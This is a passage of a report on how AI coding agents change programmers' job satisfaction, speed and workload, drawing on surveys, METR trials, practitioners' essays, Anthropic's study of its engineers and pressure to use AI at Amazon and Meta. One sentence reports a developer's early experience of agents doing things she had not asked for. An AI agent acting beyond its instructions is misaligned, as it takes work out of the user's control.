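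The ratings for writing code are harder to believe. On average, people rated themselves as writing as much original code with AI as without it, yet 82% of Vella and Blincoe's respondents said they spent less time writing code. Individual ratings varied, with 20 people rating the statement higher with AI, 16 lower and 12 the same. Some may have counted code that the AI wrote at their request, and others only what they typed. Agreeing with a statement is also different from reporting hours, so the ratings are weak evidence that Daniel would still do as much of the writing himself.

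Repetition hardly changed with AI. Most people (35 of 48) gave the same rating for solving problems that matter to users, while ten gave a lower rating with AI and three a higher one. Ruth might have expected less repetition and more useful problem-solving if AI frees people from drudgery to work on things that matter to users. Many ratings were already near the top of the scale without AI, however, so there was little room for improvement.

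The differences were larger among people who had programmed for five years or more. Averaged over all 26 statements, with the negative ones reversed, their ratings fell from 3.84 without AI to 3.20 with it. Ratings from less experienced people fell from 3.56 to 3.46. Mali and colleagues call this an experience gradient. Experienced programmers may have had more to lose, but about half of the difference between the two falls comes from their higher ratings of programming without AI, which might be partly nostalgia. The less experienced group had 14 people, eight of them students, and 12 of the 14 had programmed without AI for two years at most. They may have had less to lose, or too little experience without AI to know what they had lost. The researchers chose the five-year dividing line after they had collected the answers.

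A lower average is not necessarily a loss, either. The biggest fall, from 4.19 to 2.46, was in searching documentation and online forums, which few programmers will mind doing less often.

The sample is small, and respondents volunteered through a university mailing list or online communities, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. Respondents gave both ratings side by side, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference, and they had to remember what programming without AI was like. Their opinions about AI may also have affected their answers. Another nine people, who had never programmed with AI, expected it to reduce how much original code they wrote by 1.67 points, but users reported no such fall.

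The most important limitation is that nobody asked the respondents how satisfied they were with their jobs. Changes in deep focus and control are a good reason to expect job satisfaction to change, but pay, colleagues and pride in the finished product could outweigh them.

### Satisfied with the tool but no more fulfilled

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues came closer to asking about the job itself. Before their field study, they asked the 22 SAP developers whether they agreed with the statement "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work." Ten disagreed, more than for any other statement about AI at work. Yet 16 of the 22 said they were satisfied or very satisfied with AI tools, and nobody was dissatisfied. So at least four people were satisfied with the tools but disagreed that AI made them more fulfilled, which is direct evidence, though from very few people, that a person can have one without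 the other.

At least 60% of the Copilot users in GitHub's 2022 survey agreed with a similar statement. The two groups are not comparable, because GitHub surveyed people who had volunteered to try a new product and the other group was 22 employees of one company, so the difference may not mean that working with AI has become less fulfilling. In both surveys, people who disagreed did not necessarily feel less fulfilled than before.

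The researchers suggest that AI partly automates hands-on coding, which many developers enjoy, and leaves them to define problems and check results. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing the answers of people who love writing code with those of people who don't. One participant, by contrast, said the study had shown "how much I enjoy no longer writing my own comments and unit tests", the same tasks that programmers wanted to hand off in 2024.

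The developers also kept a diary of their normal work for three days, recording 445 tasks. They used AI in just over half of their development tasks, such as coding and debugging, and found those tasks more mentally demanding than the ones they did without it (an average rating of 4.72 against 4.14). They did not feel reliably more productive with AI. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think the extra effort came from switching between tools and checking the output. They doubt that the developers saved AI for the hardest problems, because the developers said they used it mainly for routine work.

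In short exercises set by researchers, though, developers who used either AI code suggestions or an AI chat window finished sooner and found the task less demanding than those who worked without AI. Those who used both in the same task got neither benefit. Checking code for a real product may take more effort because the code has to work with everything already there, whereas the exercises were small and self-contained.

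*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of satisfaction with AI tools. Of the 62 programmers surveyed, all of whom had used AI for coding, 71% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tools. The researchers had invited 1,231 people who had previously said they used AI, and only about one in twenty completed the survey, so the figure may be inaccurate. It also covers only satisfaction with the tools.

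The larger part of this study used activity logs from the programming software of 800 other people, covering October 2022 to October 2024. Half came to use an AI assistant every month, and half never used that assistant. The amount each AI user typed grew by an average of 587 characters a month, compared with 75 among the others, and the number of deletions also grew much faster. AI users also switched back to their programming window from other programs increasingly often. These switches rose by about 6.4 a month, so after two years AI users were making roughly 150 more each month than at the start. The others made fewer switches over time.

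Only 26% of the people surveyed thought that AI had made them switch between tasks or lines of thought more often, and 53% noticed no change. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes how people work in ways they do not notice. This may well be right, but the logs and the survey cover different people, and those who took up AI may also have been getting busier for other reasons. A programmer who changes windows to look something up and comes straight back may also stay absorbed throughout.

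### Felt speed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) gives stronger evidence that programmers can misjudge how AI affects them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 that compared programmers' estimates with the time they actually took. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on well-known open-source projects they regularly worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

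The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Vella and Blincoe note that the developers still thought afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. METR put it between about 2% and 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the same data with a method designed for small samples and got a range from slightly below zero to about 42%, so it is just possible that AI made no difference to speed. But both ranges are far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

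The slowdown finding is out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong with it. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even on some of their tasks. They may have been the developers whom AI helped most, in which case the experiment understated its benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken. The nine developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI. Becker and colleagues believe that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but call their data very weak evidence of how much.

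When people refuse to work without a tool, it suggests that they like it or depend on it, but Daniel might refuse just to meet his deadlines.

METR has since tried a method that never requires anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it can't show how fast people would have been without AI. But it does show how quickly results about one generation of tools go out of date.

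Developers' mistake about their own speed may be more lasting. METR (2026) acknowledged when it published a survey about AI use that people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. The 84% of engineers who told Vella and Blincoe that AI made them more productive were reporting how productive they felt, and some could have been wrong. One possible reason is that work seems to take less time when it takes less effort, so a tool could feel fast because it is pleasant to use.

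Unlike a report of working faster, a developer's report of being bored this afternoon can't be proved wrong by timing the work. But developers can easily misremember how much they enjoyed programming three years ago, and the ratings that Mali and colleagues collected for work without AI depend partly on such memories. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre's pager study avoided this problem by having people report how they felt at the time. The diary study of SAP developers came closest to doing this for work with AI, but the developers recorded their mental effort and productivity, not their enjoyment.

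## The divide between those who enjoy coding and those who want the result, 2025 and 2026

The surveys and diary studies of 2024 to 2026 seldom asked programmers whether they enjoyed their work. Programmers took up the question themselves, mostly in essays on their own websites, and the idea that AI divides them into those who enjoy coding and those who want the result comes largely from these essays. The essays can't show how many programmers are in each group, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to write one. They are more useful for working out exactly what the writers think they have lost.

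### An identity crisis becomes a split

Annie Vella published one of the first in March 2025, between the two surveys of engineers she ran with Blincoe. She wrote that many engineers "found our identity in building things" rather than in managing or overseeing them, as quoted in Conffab's *How AI Is Redefining Software Engineering with Annie Vella* (2025). She expected a few hundred readers and got over 65,000 views, according to LeadDev's *Managing the AI-driven developer identity crisis* (2026). She told LeadDev that someone who took pride in writing the cleverest algorithm has little to boast about once anyone can have an agent write it. That person loses standing as well as enjoyment, and Gheaus and Herzog would classify the lost standing under recognition.

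In *The Programmer Identity Crisis*, the front-end engineer Simon Højberg (2025) described a culture of wonder and elegant puzzle-solving that programmers inherited from the early hackers, and thought it was under threat. He complained that programmers would now write specifications and switch between several agents while the machines solved the puzzles. He also complained about colleagues who submit AI-written code they have only skimmed, so that the reviewer is the first person to check it properly. Willison (2025) quotes the second complaint, in which Højberg calls such colleagues "slop-jockeys".

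A commentator objected to that word in Conffab's *The Programmer Identity Crisis* (2025). The commentator had taken decades to realise that writing code had only ever been a means of building products and solving problems. The commentator also suggested that the kind of software matters, because in systems engineering every line can affect speed or security, while in product engineering code is a tool for solving a user's problem. If that is right, part of the divide comes from the job rather than the person, and Daniel might be happier on a team that writes operating systems.

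Vella and Højberg wrote mainly about what programmers have in common, but the technologist Ben Werdmuller predicted "a real split" between two groups, in a passage that Willison (2026) posted on 2 January. He wrote that outcome-driven people are excited to test their work with users sooner, while process-driven people get their meaning from the engineering itself and are upset at having it taken away. These groups are close to what this report calls product-oriented and process-oriented workers. Reece (2026), a developer who quoted the same passage, asked whether the art is the engineering or the final product, and by MacIntyre's account of painting it would be both.

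### Brennan on automating what we do not value

Three weeks later Stephen Brennan (2026), in *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, tried to explain why he stopped having fun whenever he used Anthropic's coding agent, although others said that agents had made computers fun again. His argument goes like this:

1. People automate tasks when they value the result and not the doing. Brennan owns a dishwasher because he wants clean dishes.
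2. A coding agent automates creating and understanding software.
3. People who love using one must therefore value creating and understanding software far less than they value having it.
4. Brennan values creating and understanding software for their own sake, so he will probably never love such a tool, even if he uses it.

The first step of the argument is too strong, because people also automate things they enjoy when they are short of time or their employer wants it done. Some people love agents because they can now make things they could never have made by hand, but that is little evidence of how they feel about the programming they can do. The argument works better as an account of Brennan than as a way to tell what other people value.

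He finds boilerplate, the standard code that programs repeatedly need, dull and is glad to hand it over. He suggests being honest about the goal of each project. He could buy a scarf cheaply, so when he knits one, the scarf is clearly not the whole purpose. Similarly, he used to say he wanted to make a program when he really wanted to learn something by making it. Having an agent write the program would defeat that purpose.

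Brennan, who fixes bugs in Linux for customers, writes code partly to reproduce a bug and get familiar with it. He says he learns something each time that helps with later bugs. If he is right, his enjoyment leads him to do something his employer needs, which in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is a reason to protect that enjoyment. But the benefit arrives slowly and is hard to measure. Brennan concedes that the economy may not value his learning in the short term, and he is optimistic only as long as the job continues to reward understanding.

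### Orchard and the writers he answered

In February 2026 two veteran programmers published laments. James Randall wrote in *I Started Programming When I Was 7* that after 42 years he was still doing the same job, but "with the interesting bits hollowed out". A model now found the elegant solution, while he directed, reviewed and corrected its work. He said he was good at this and was building faster than ever, but found it less satisfying than the old work.

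In *We mourn our craft*, Nolan Lawson (2026) thought that agents could already write better code than he or his readers could, and told doubters to wait six months. A senior programmer could refuse to use agents on principle, he argued, but younger colleagues would soon produce far more, and their boss would ask why the senior programmer was paid more. He thought anyone with a mortgage and a family would give in. Lawson expected to miss shaping code by hand, chasing a bug until two in the morning, and being able to say "I made this."

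Les Orchard answered both in March in *Grief and the AI Split*. He thought the divide had always existed. Before AI, "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people" wrote code by hand with the same tools and shipped the same products, so nobody could see their different motives. Now they can let the machine write the code or insist on writing it themselves, and their choice shows which group they belong to. Orchard counts himself among the make-it-go people. As a child he learned BASIC, a beginners' programming language, to make things happen on a screen, and then learned a much harder language only because BASIC was too slow.

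He had also grieved, but for the open web and his changing career. He considers this a different loss from Randall's and Lawson's, with a different remedy. People who mourn the craft may have to find it elsewhere or accept that work will feel different, and telling them to adapt does not help. Those who mourn changed circumstances, as he did, can learn new tools and push for the web they want.

Some evidence supports the claim that the divide is older than AI. In *Coding nostalgia*, Reece (2026) recalls talking with Daniel Jalkut on their podcast, Core Intuition, about programmers who love the craft more than the output. Reece does not miss the late nights that Lawson describes. He suspects that his fond memories are of being young, and if he could go back he would spend more time with his children and less writing code. Age probably accounts for some of the grief. Many of these writers have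 programmed for decades, and in the survey by Mali and colleagues, experienced programmers' ratings fell furthest with AI. But Orchard and Randall both started programming at seven, in the 1980s, and came to different conclusions, and a 23-year-old reader who replied to Lawson also hated AI in programming.

The claim that choices reveal motives is much weaker. Lawson and Randall both use agents, so Orchard's test would class them both as make-it-go people. The test fails for a reason Lawson had already given, which is that a person with a mortgage takes the option that keeps the job. The two kinds of grief overlap more than Orchard suggests, since Randall also mourns the promise of early computing, which he thinks companies turned into surveillance and advertising. Orchard's own grief may not be the easier one to act on, because Daniel can write code by hand on Saturday but can't restore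 the open web.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

The first sizeable study of whether people miss writing code by hand came from Anthropic, which sells Claude, an AI model that writes code. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them, and it published the results in December (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier by their own recollection, and thought it made them 50% more productive.

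The interviews contain clear examples of both of Orchard's types. One engineer, who had been programming for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another said that a day of prompting Claude was "not very fun or fulfilling" compared with putting on music and getting absorbed in writing code. A third missed parts of the work but was so much more productive that they would gladly give those up. A fourth had expected to be scared or bored by now but was excited instead. This engineer said, "I thought that I really enjoyed writing code", but had found that they actually enjoyed what the code made possible.

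Anthropic concludes that people's reactions seem to depend on which parts of software engineering they find most meaningful. The quotations fit this conclusion, but Anthropic did not say how many interviewees missed coding and how many did not. It also did not measure what they found meaningful separately from how they felt about Claude, and someone who misses coding will naturally name coding as the meaningful part.

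Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting that its product makes engineers productive and excited. The respondents were its employees and did not answer anonymously, and the company warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. About half answered a post on internal message channels. The rest were 64 of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond. These problems matter most for the favourable answers, because an engineer who tells an employer, by name, that working with its main product isn't fulfilling probably means it.

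In August 2025, more than half of the study's respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and people could still keep the tasks they liked. One said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to give it to Claude. Respondents estimated that they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, so they may have liked, or at least not minded, doing the rest. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). He had not made even a small edit by hand for over two months, and by then an engineer who wanted to save the exciting tasks would have been very unusual.

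### People who fit neither type

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, is hard to fit into the division between programmers who enjoy coding and those who want the result. It is pure craft, because users never see it. The Anthropic engineer who gladly gave up some of the pleasures of coding named the "zen flow state" of refactoring as one of them. But other engineers said Claude let them clean up badly structured code that they would otherwise have left alone, and small improvements like these made up 8.6% of the tasks employees gave to the coding agent. AI therefore takes some of the enjoyment out of refactoring for programmers who like being absorbed in it, but adds to it for those who like leaving code in good order.

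Another Anthropic employee found working with Claude more fun because they could be pickier with it than with people. Such workers care a great deal about craft, but their satisfaction comes from the quality of the code, not from having written it. "Craft-lover" is therefore a misleading name for a process-oriented worker.

Brian Rinaldi fits both types. In *The Joy of Programming* (October 2026), he writes that he loved coding for the creativity and the problem-solving, and that AI has made the creativity better and the problem-solving much worse. He had often had ideas that he lacked the skills or spare time to build. With an agent, he built a video game for his company's conference booth, in which players win by solving coding problems, and it was better than anything he would have made by hand. But he also remembers the thrill, in 1996, of working out how an online grade book could handle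 any teacher's system of weighting marks, and that thrill is now almost entirely gone. He could still solve such problems himself, but sees no reason to spend hours on something an agent will do in minutes. Even problems that take a lot of work alongside the agent leave him feeling empty.

Rinaldi cares a lot about both process and product, so two separate scores would describe him better than a single scale from process-oriented to product-oriented. The single scale would put him in the middle, next to people who don't care much about either. Caring about both would also explain how he can say, without contradicting himself, that AI improved his work and spoiled it. He feels the loss more deeply than the gain, though he points out that people generally do.

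How someone weighs the craft against the result may change over time. Seven months after his lament, Randall wrote in *The return of the bedroom coder* that he had made his peace. He still thought the loss was real and permanent, but had decided that the trade was worth it. In his spare time he had built a whole strategy game that he could not otherwise have finished alongside the rest of his life. He chose which problems to give to AI, and did some things by hand, "slowly, badly, because doing them is the point." He said he had learned nothing new since February about what AI could do. His feelings had changed, so a survey would probably have recorded different answers from him at the two times.

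Some programmers think the real disagreement is over quality, and that AI separates people who cared whether code was good from people who never did. *The Death of the Software Craftsman* (2026) opens with a verse mocking the belief that all programmers want quality. The essay argues that every technique for building software well exists so that a person can understand the system, and that AI is making those techniques useless. Højberg similarly complains about colleagues who skim their own code.

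But people on both sides of Orchard's divide can care about quality. Ruth wants her features to keep working, and plenty of programmers have enjoyed writing ingenious code that nobody else could follow. If quality were the whole issue, the unhappy programmers would feel better once agents wrote excellent code. Lawson already believed that agents wrote better code than he did, or soon would, and Rinaldi likes what the agent built. Concern about quality explains some of the anger at colleagues, but it can't explain either man's sense of loss.

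Other losses are social. In *A programmer's loss of a social identity*, Gauer (2026) wrote about losing something he had shared with other programmers. He told LeadDev that he can no longer assume he will have plenty to talk about with any programmer he meets. A reader of Lawson's first essay recalled contributing two small changes to Pinafore, a program Lawson maintained, and said Lawson had tidied up the code and credited the reader by name. With AI, the reader could perhaps have made a private version of Pinafore, but the two would never have met. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues now came with questions less often. This is what Gheaus and Herzog call community, and both Ruth and Daniel could miss it.

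### Does craft move to a higher level?

A common consolation is that programming has changed like this before. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which gives the processor individual instructions, and then moved to languages such as C, which a program called a compiler translates into those instructions. Hanselman (2026), in *Is the craft dead?*, says that the arrival of AI is just like that move, and that taste and craftsmanship still have value. Orchard says the puzzle became more abstract but "never stopped being a puzzle" as he went from placing bytes in a home computer's memory to writing functions and then to designing whole systems.

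Randall had considered this in February and was only half convinced. In earlier transitions, he had learned the new tool and applied the skills he already had, but AI changed what it meant to be good at the job. He also had little patience with a young programmer who complained that AI had left them not really knowing what was going on, since that programmer's code already ran on many layers of software they had never looked at.

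The comparison with compilers overlooks that agents also choose how to solve the problem. Someone writing in C still had to decide how to find the shortest route between two towns, and the compiler only translated that solution into processor instructions. An agent asked for the shortest route chooses the method too. If Daniel's favourite part is finding the method, agents can take over work that compilers left to him. The work that remains depends on the job. Vella told LeadDev that she hates hearing managers promise engineers "higher-value work" and asked whether anyone could explain what it is. A manager at the digital agency Fueled gave LeadDev one answer: how the software is structured, which problems it solves, and how robust, testable and secure it is. That is real work, but a team of eight may not need all eight people to do it.

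In *The diminished art of coding*, Lawson (2026) accepts Orchard's terms and says that the make-it-go people have won. He now thinks about architecture, testing and monitoring, and has stopped fussing over names and comments because the agent will probably undo his corrections. He compares himself to a carpenter who now draws blueprints for an IKEA factory, which takes artistry, though nobody minds if a table or two comes out with splinters. He sometimes admired other people's code as one might admire Mozart, but when he reviews an agent's code, his mind wanders to what the person had asked for. He has taken up painting and picked up his guitar again, and he advises programmers who want art to look for it outside their jobs.

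For *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), Starr, Mann and Storey interviewed 12 professional developers in 2025, all with at least ten years' experience, about how they get going on a task and keep going. They interviewed eight of them again in 2026, by which time many were using agents. The researchers define momentum as the experience of making progress towards a task's goal, and distinguish it from flow, which is immersion in the task.

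Two of the developers independently compared a task to a hill. On the way up, the goal is unclear, and the developer explores, tries things and throws them away. Several felt anxious at this stage because they did not know whether they would find a solution. At the top, the developer sees what to do, and on the way down writes the remaining code. One described feeling elated during the descent as everything worked.

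In the second interviews, developers said that working with agents still involved the climb of understanding the problem and making a good plan, and that this was much of the work, which supports Hanselman and Orchard. The descent had become much shorter, because an agent can write the code quickly once the plan is clear. One developer wondered whether working with agents was so tiring because the next climb begins at once. Suppose a task used to take three hours of climbing and five of descent, and an agent cuts the descent to half an hour. In an eight-hour day, the developer now spends nearly seven hours climbing instead of three.

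Another developer said that writing code used to put them into a deep, almost meditative state. That now "happens much less", because they may have several agents running and move between them, reviewing and redirecting their work. Yet they feel a stronger sense of forward motion than before. They added that people can shift from caring about the implementation to caring about the outcome, which suggests that a person's place on Orchard's divide can change.

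One developer wrote this account after reading the researchers' paper, and largely in its vocabulary. The researchers had also picked people who had talked about flow in an earlier study. Starr has a developer tool that includes measures of momentum, and Mann works for a company that sells AI tools for delivering software. But the loss of immersion is consistent with the fall in deep focus that Mali and colleagues found. Starr and colleagues plausibly suggest that immersion depends on seeing one step after another, so a developer who has to get their bearings again each time an agent finishes may never reach it.

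The argument that programming has moved to a higher level is right that hard thinking remains, but the enjoyment doesn't necessarily move with it. Programmers who liked working out a solution may be content, but those who liked writing the code with music on, once the solution was clear, have lost most of what they enjoyed. Randall seems to prefer working out the solution. He found the old feeling again during two weeks spent finding out why his game's computer players made moves that were "individually defensible and collectively idiotic", a question he says no model could have answered for him. He decided that the feeling had never really come from typing.

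That last condition may not hold for long. Between February and August 2025, the share of coding-agent sessions at Anthropic that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. Rinaldi's agent already solves the kind of problem that used to thrill him. If agents keep getting better at such problems, people who moved to higher-level work to keep solving puzzles will have to move again, and some jobs may not have higher-level work to move to.

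### A study that would test the divide

Orchard thinks AI exposed motives people already had. That may be true of the Anthropic engineer who "thought" they enjoyed writing code. But the engineer may also have enjoyed it at the time and come to care more about results because that is what the job now offers. Essays and interviews from after the change can't show which happened, since people reconstruct what they used to enjoy. The delegation survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues can't show it either, because it did not separate enjoying the work from enjoying the resulting feature.

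Researchers would have to measure motives before people get agents and then follow the same people. By late 2026 that means finding employers, perhaps banks or defence contractors, that have kept agents out for security reasons and are about to let them in. The study could run as follows:

1. Everyone rates separately how much they enjoy working out a method, writing the code, understanding a system and seeing the product in use, and how much they care about its quality. Separate ratings would keep Rinaldi from looking like someone who is indifferent to everything.
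2. Everyone also takes a practical test, because people may not know their own motives. Halfway through an interesting problem, the researchers offer a correct solution, with no loss of pay or credit. Ruth would take it and go on to the next thing, and Daniel would ask for another hour.
3. A lottery decides which teams get agents now and which wait a year.
4. During the year, people report at random moments what they are doing and whether they are enjoying it, and every few months they rate their job as a whole. The researchers keep surveying anyone who stops using the agent or leaves the company.
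5. At the end, everyone repeats the ratings and the practical test.

If Orchard is right, people's first scores will predict whether working with an agent makes them happier or less happy, and those scores will hardly change. If people adapt, those with agents will gradually come to care more about results, while those still waiting for agents will not. If the divide is about quality, people's ratings for quality will predict their reactions better than their ratings for enjoyment, and those who care about quality will be content wherever the agent's code is good.

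The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose half the programmers resemble Ruth and gain 0.3 points of job satisfaction on a five-point scale, and the other half resemble Daniel and lose 0.3. If ratings typically differ from the average by about a point, the researchers would need roughly 350 programmers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two groups, and four times as many if the effects were half as big. They would need even more if they assigned whole teams, because teammates share a manager and a workload.

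They would also need to record each team's targets. If managers raise the targets as soon as teams start using agents, Ruth could become as miserable as Daniel, and the cause would be the higher target, not the loss of hand-written code.

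## Pressure to produce faster, 2025 and 2026

A company that gives its programmers coding agents has to decide how they should use the time saved. They could go home early, tidy up old code, write some new code by hand or deliver more features. Reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe companies that wanted more features and programmers who felt they had little choice but to use AI to produce them.

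### How the expected pace rises

For someone like Daniel, the pressure could build up as follows:

1. An agent cuts the time it takes to finish a feature.
2. Ruth spends the hours she saves on finishing more features.
3. Their manager sees that eight features a week are possible and starts to plan around eight.
4. Daniel still finishes four, as he always has, and now looks slow.
5. If he refuses to use the agent, the target stays at eight and he misses it, so he uses the agent.

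Economists speak of a ratchet effect when a manager uses workers' good results to set them a higher target. Martin Weitzman analysed a simple version in 1980:

next target = current target + a fraction of (output − current target)

Suppose Daniel's target is four features a week, he finishes eight, and each quarter his manager raises the target by half the excess. The target rises to six, then seven, then 7.5. If he finishes only five a week, it rises to 4.5 after the first quarter. Workers who expect this have a reason to hide how fast they could work.

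The sociologist Donald Roy saw men do this in the 1940s, when he spent almost a year operating a drill in the factory where Burawoy would work thirty years later. The company paid for each piece a man finished, as Roy (1952) describes in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*. On jobs with a generous price, the men stopped once they had earned about $1.25 an hour and idled for the rest of the shift. They believed that if anyone turned in more, the company would time the job again and cut the price. They also worked slowly on jobs with a poor price, because the company guaranteed a minimum hourly wage and extra effort earned them little or nothing.

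The men could keep to their limit because managers didn't know how fast each job could be done, and because nearly everyone went along with it. Programmers used to have similar protection. Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* quotes the economist Lawrence Katz as saying that a complicated project might take a month or two and nobody could monitor it, which left programmers a lot of slack. Now the work goes quickly and the company can monitor all of it.

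Programmers may also be too worried about their jobs to hold back. In a laboratory experiment published in 2011, Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval found that people almost stopped hiding their ability when either employers competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. A fast worker with several possible employers can leave one who raises the target, and a worker with several rivals may lose the job by holding back. After years of layoffs in the technology industry, many programmers probably face that risk of losing their jobs to rivals.

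Colleagues can raise the pace even if the manager does nothing. Suppose a company gives its top rating to the best three programmers in every ten. If all ten double their output, the same three may still get the top rating, but anyone who goes back to the old pace alone will come last. Customers do benefit, because they get twice as many features.

### Rach Smith's account

In *The nature of my job has completely changed*, software developer Rach Smith (2026) describes being unable to opt out of using AI agents. She found that they wrote bad code at first and later did things she hadn't asked for. She learned to give them very specific requirements and to make them check their assumptions with her. She now gets working code, with tests to prove it, orders of magnitude faster than before.

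She writes, "I do not like working this way". Writing code to create things has been her special interest for almost her whole life. Now she writes requirements, answers the agent's questions, reads its code and tests the results. She finds no flow in this, and four hours of it feel like six. But she can't go back, because expectations about speed have changed. She used to be a high performer, but colleagues with AI would now easily deliver more than she could on her own. She doesn't think she could justify working the old way by telling them that the new way is less fun.

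Smith doesn't mention an order from a manager or a numerical target. In a survey that asked only whether AI made her faster, she would count as a success. She seems to be unhappy both because she dislikes reading and directing and because she feels unable to do less of them. An employer could slow the pace without changing the agent.

### One week with two kinds of worker

A hypothetical 40-hour week helps separate the two causes. Working by hand, a programmer finishes four features, spending 16 hours writing code, 8 checking it and 16 on meetings and other work. With an agent, each feature takes half as long, so the programmer finishes eight in the same 24 hours, but spends 4 of those hours writing and 20 checking.

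Daniel, the process-oriented worker, rates an hour of writing 8 out of 10, an hour of checking 4 and an hour of other work 5. His average for a week of working by hand is (16 × 8 + 8 × 4 + 16 × 5) ÷ 40 = 6.0. Ruth, the product-oriented worker, rates every hour 5 but adds 0.25 to her weekly score for each feature she finishes. She finishes four a week by hand, so she also starts at 6.0.

| Week | Features | Writing | Checking | Other work | Daniel | Ruth |
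|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| With an agent, output doubled | 8 | 4 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| With an agent, output unchanged | 4 | 14 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours | 5.8 | 6.0 |

In the last row, four features take 12 hours, and Daniel spends the 12 hours saved writing code by hand that never becomes part of the product. He is then almost as happy as he was before the agent. When output doubles, he loses 1.2 points, of which 0.2 comes from using the agent for the original four features and 1 comes from how the company uses the time saved.

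These numbers depend on the ratings. Daniel might not enjoy writing code that nobody will use, just as the students in the Lego experiment soon lost interest in building figures that the experimenter took apart. If he rated those 12 hours at 6 instead of 8, his score would be 5.2. He might also come to like checking. Willison (2025) says it took him about 15 years to get over his dislike of reading other people's code. If Daniel rated checking at 6, he would score 5.8 even with output doubled. Ruth might get used to eight features a week and enjoy them no more than she once enjoyed four.

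Ruth and Daniel's happiness scores add up to 11.8 in both weeks with an agent, so doubling the output raises Ruth's score by as much as it lowers Daniel's. If the company let Ruth finish eight features while Daniel finished four, their scores would be 7.0 and 5.8, a total of 12.8, though adding two people's scores is a crude measure. The company would get 12 features from the pair, compared with eight by hand and 16 if both doubled their output.

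### Faster work at Amazon

The best-known report of a company raising the pace is a New York Times article from May 2025, *At Amazon, Some Coders Say Their Jobs Have Begun to Resemble Warehouse Work*. Three engineers told the newspaper that managers were pushing them to use AI, and that the company had raised its output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, by Jacobs, reports that engineers said a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within a few days. They also described teams half their former size that still had to deliver as much code.

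When a company halves a team but needs the same total output, each remaining person has to produce twice as much, even if nobody announces a new target. Engineers said that AI was optional in theory, but that they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews.

The article relies on accounts from a few engineers at a company that employs many thousands, and according to its summary, others welcomed the change. But Amazon's leaders confirmed that they wanted more speed. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told shareholders that the company had to move faster to keep competitors from gaining ground. He said that Amazon's AI assistant had cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours, and had saved 4,500 developer years in all. Few programmers would miss upgrading old applications, and even Daniel would be glad to hand that work over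 if he could spend some of the saved time on work he likes.

### Targets for using AI

Some companies have also set targets for how much people use AI, regardless of what they produce with it. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the Financial Times. People Matters reports that Amazon's senior leadership group followed progress.

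It is less clear whether AI use affected anyone's career at Amazon. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* relayed reports that managers could see how often each employee used AI, and that the company considered this in evaluations. But Roytburg (2026), in *That doesn't sound very healthy*, writes that Amazon told staff their token counts would not affect their reviews (a token is the unit of text that an AI model processes, about four characters long). Both reports could be true, since a manager can consider how often someone uses AI without looking at how many tokens they use. Several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching the numbers.

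Amazon also ranked employees internally by AI use, and some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon later closed the ranking, saying it had served its purpose of encouraging people to use AI. Employees suspected that the real reasons were the cheating and the cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026).

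An employee at Meta built a similar ranking without the company asking for one, and it gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that Meta's more than 85,000 employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of one AI model. The employee took the ranking down two days after the press reported it, but Meta kept an official dashboard for its engineers. Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce wasting tokens on purpose to reach similar targets.

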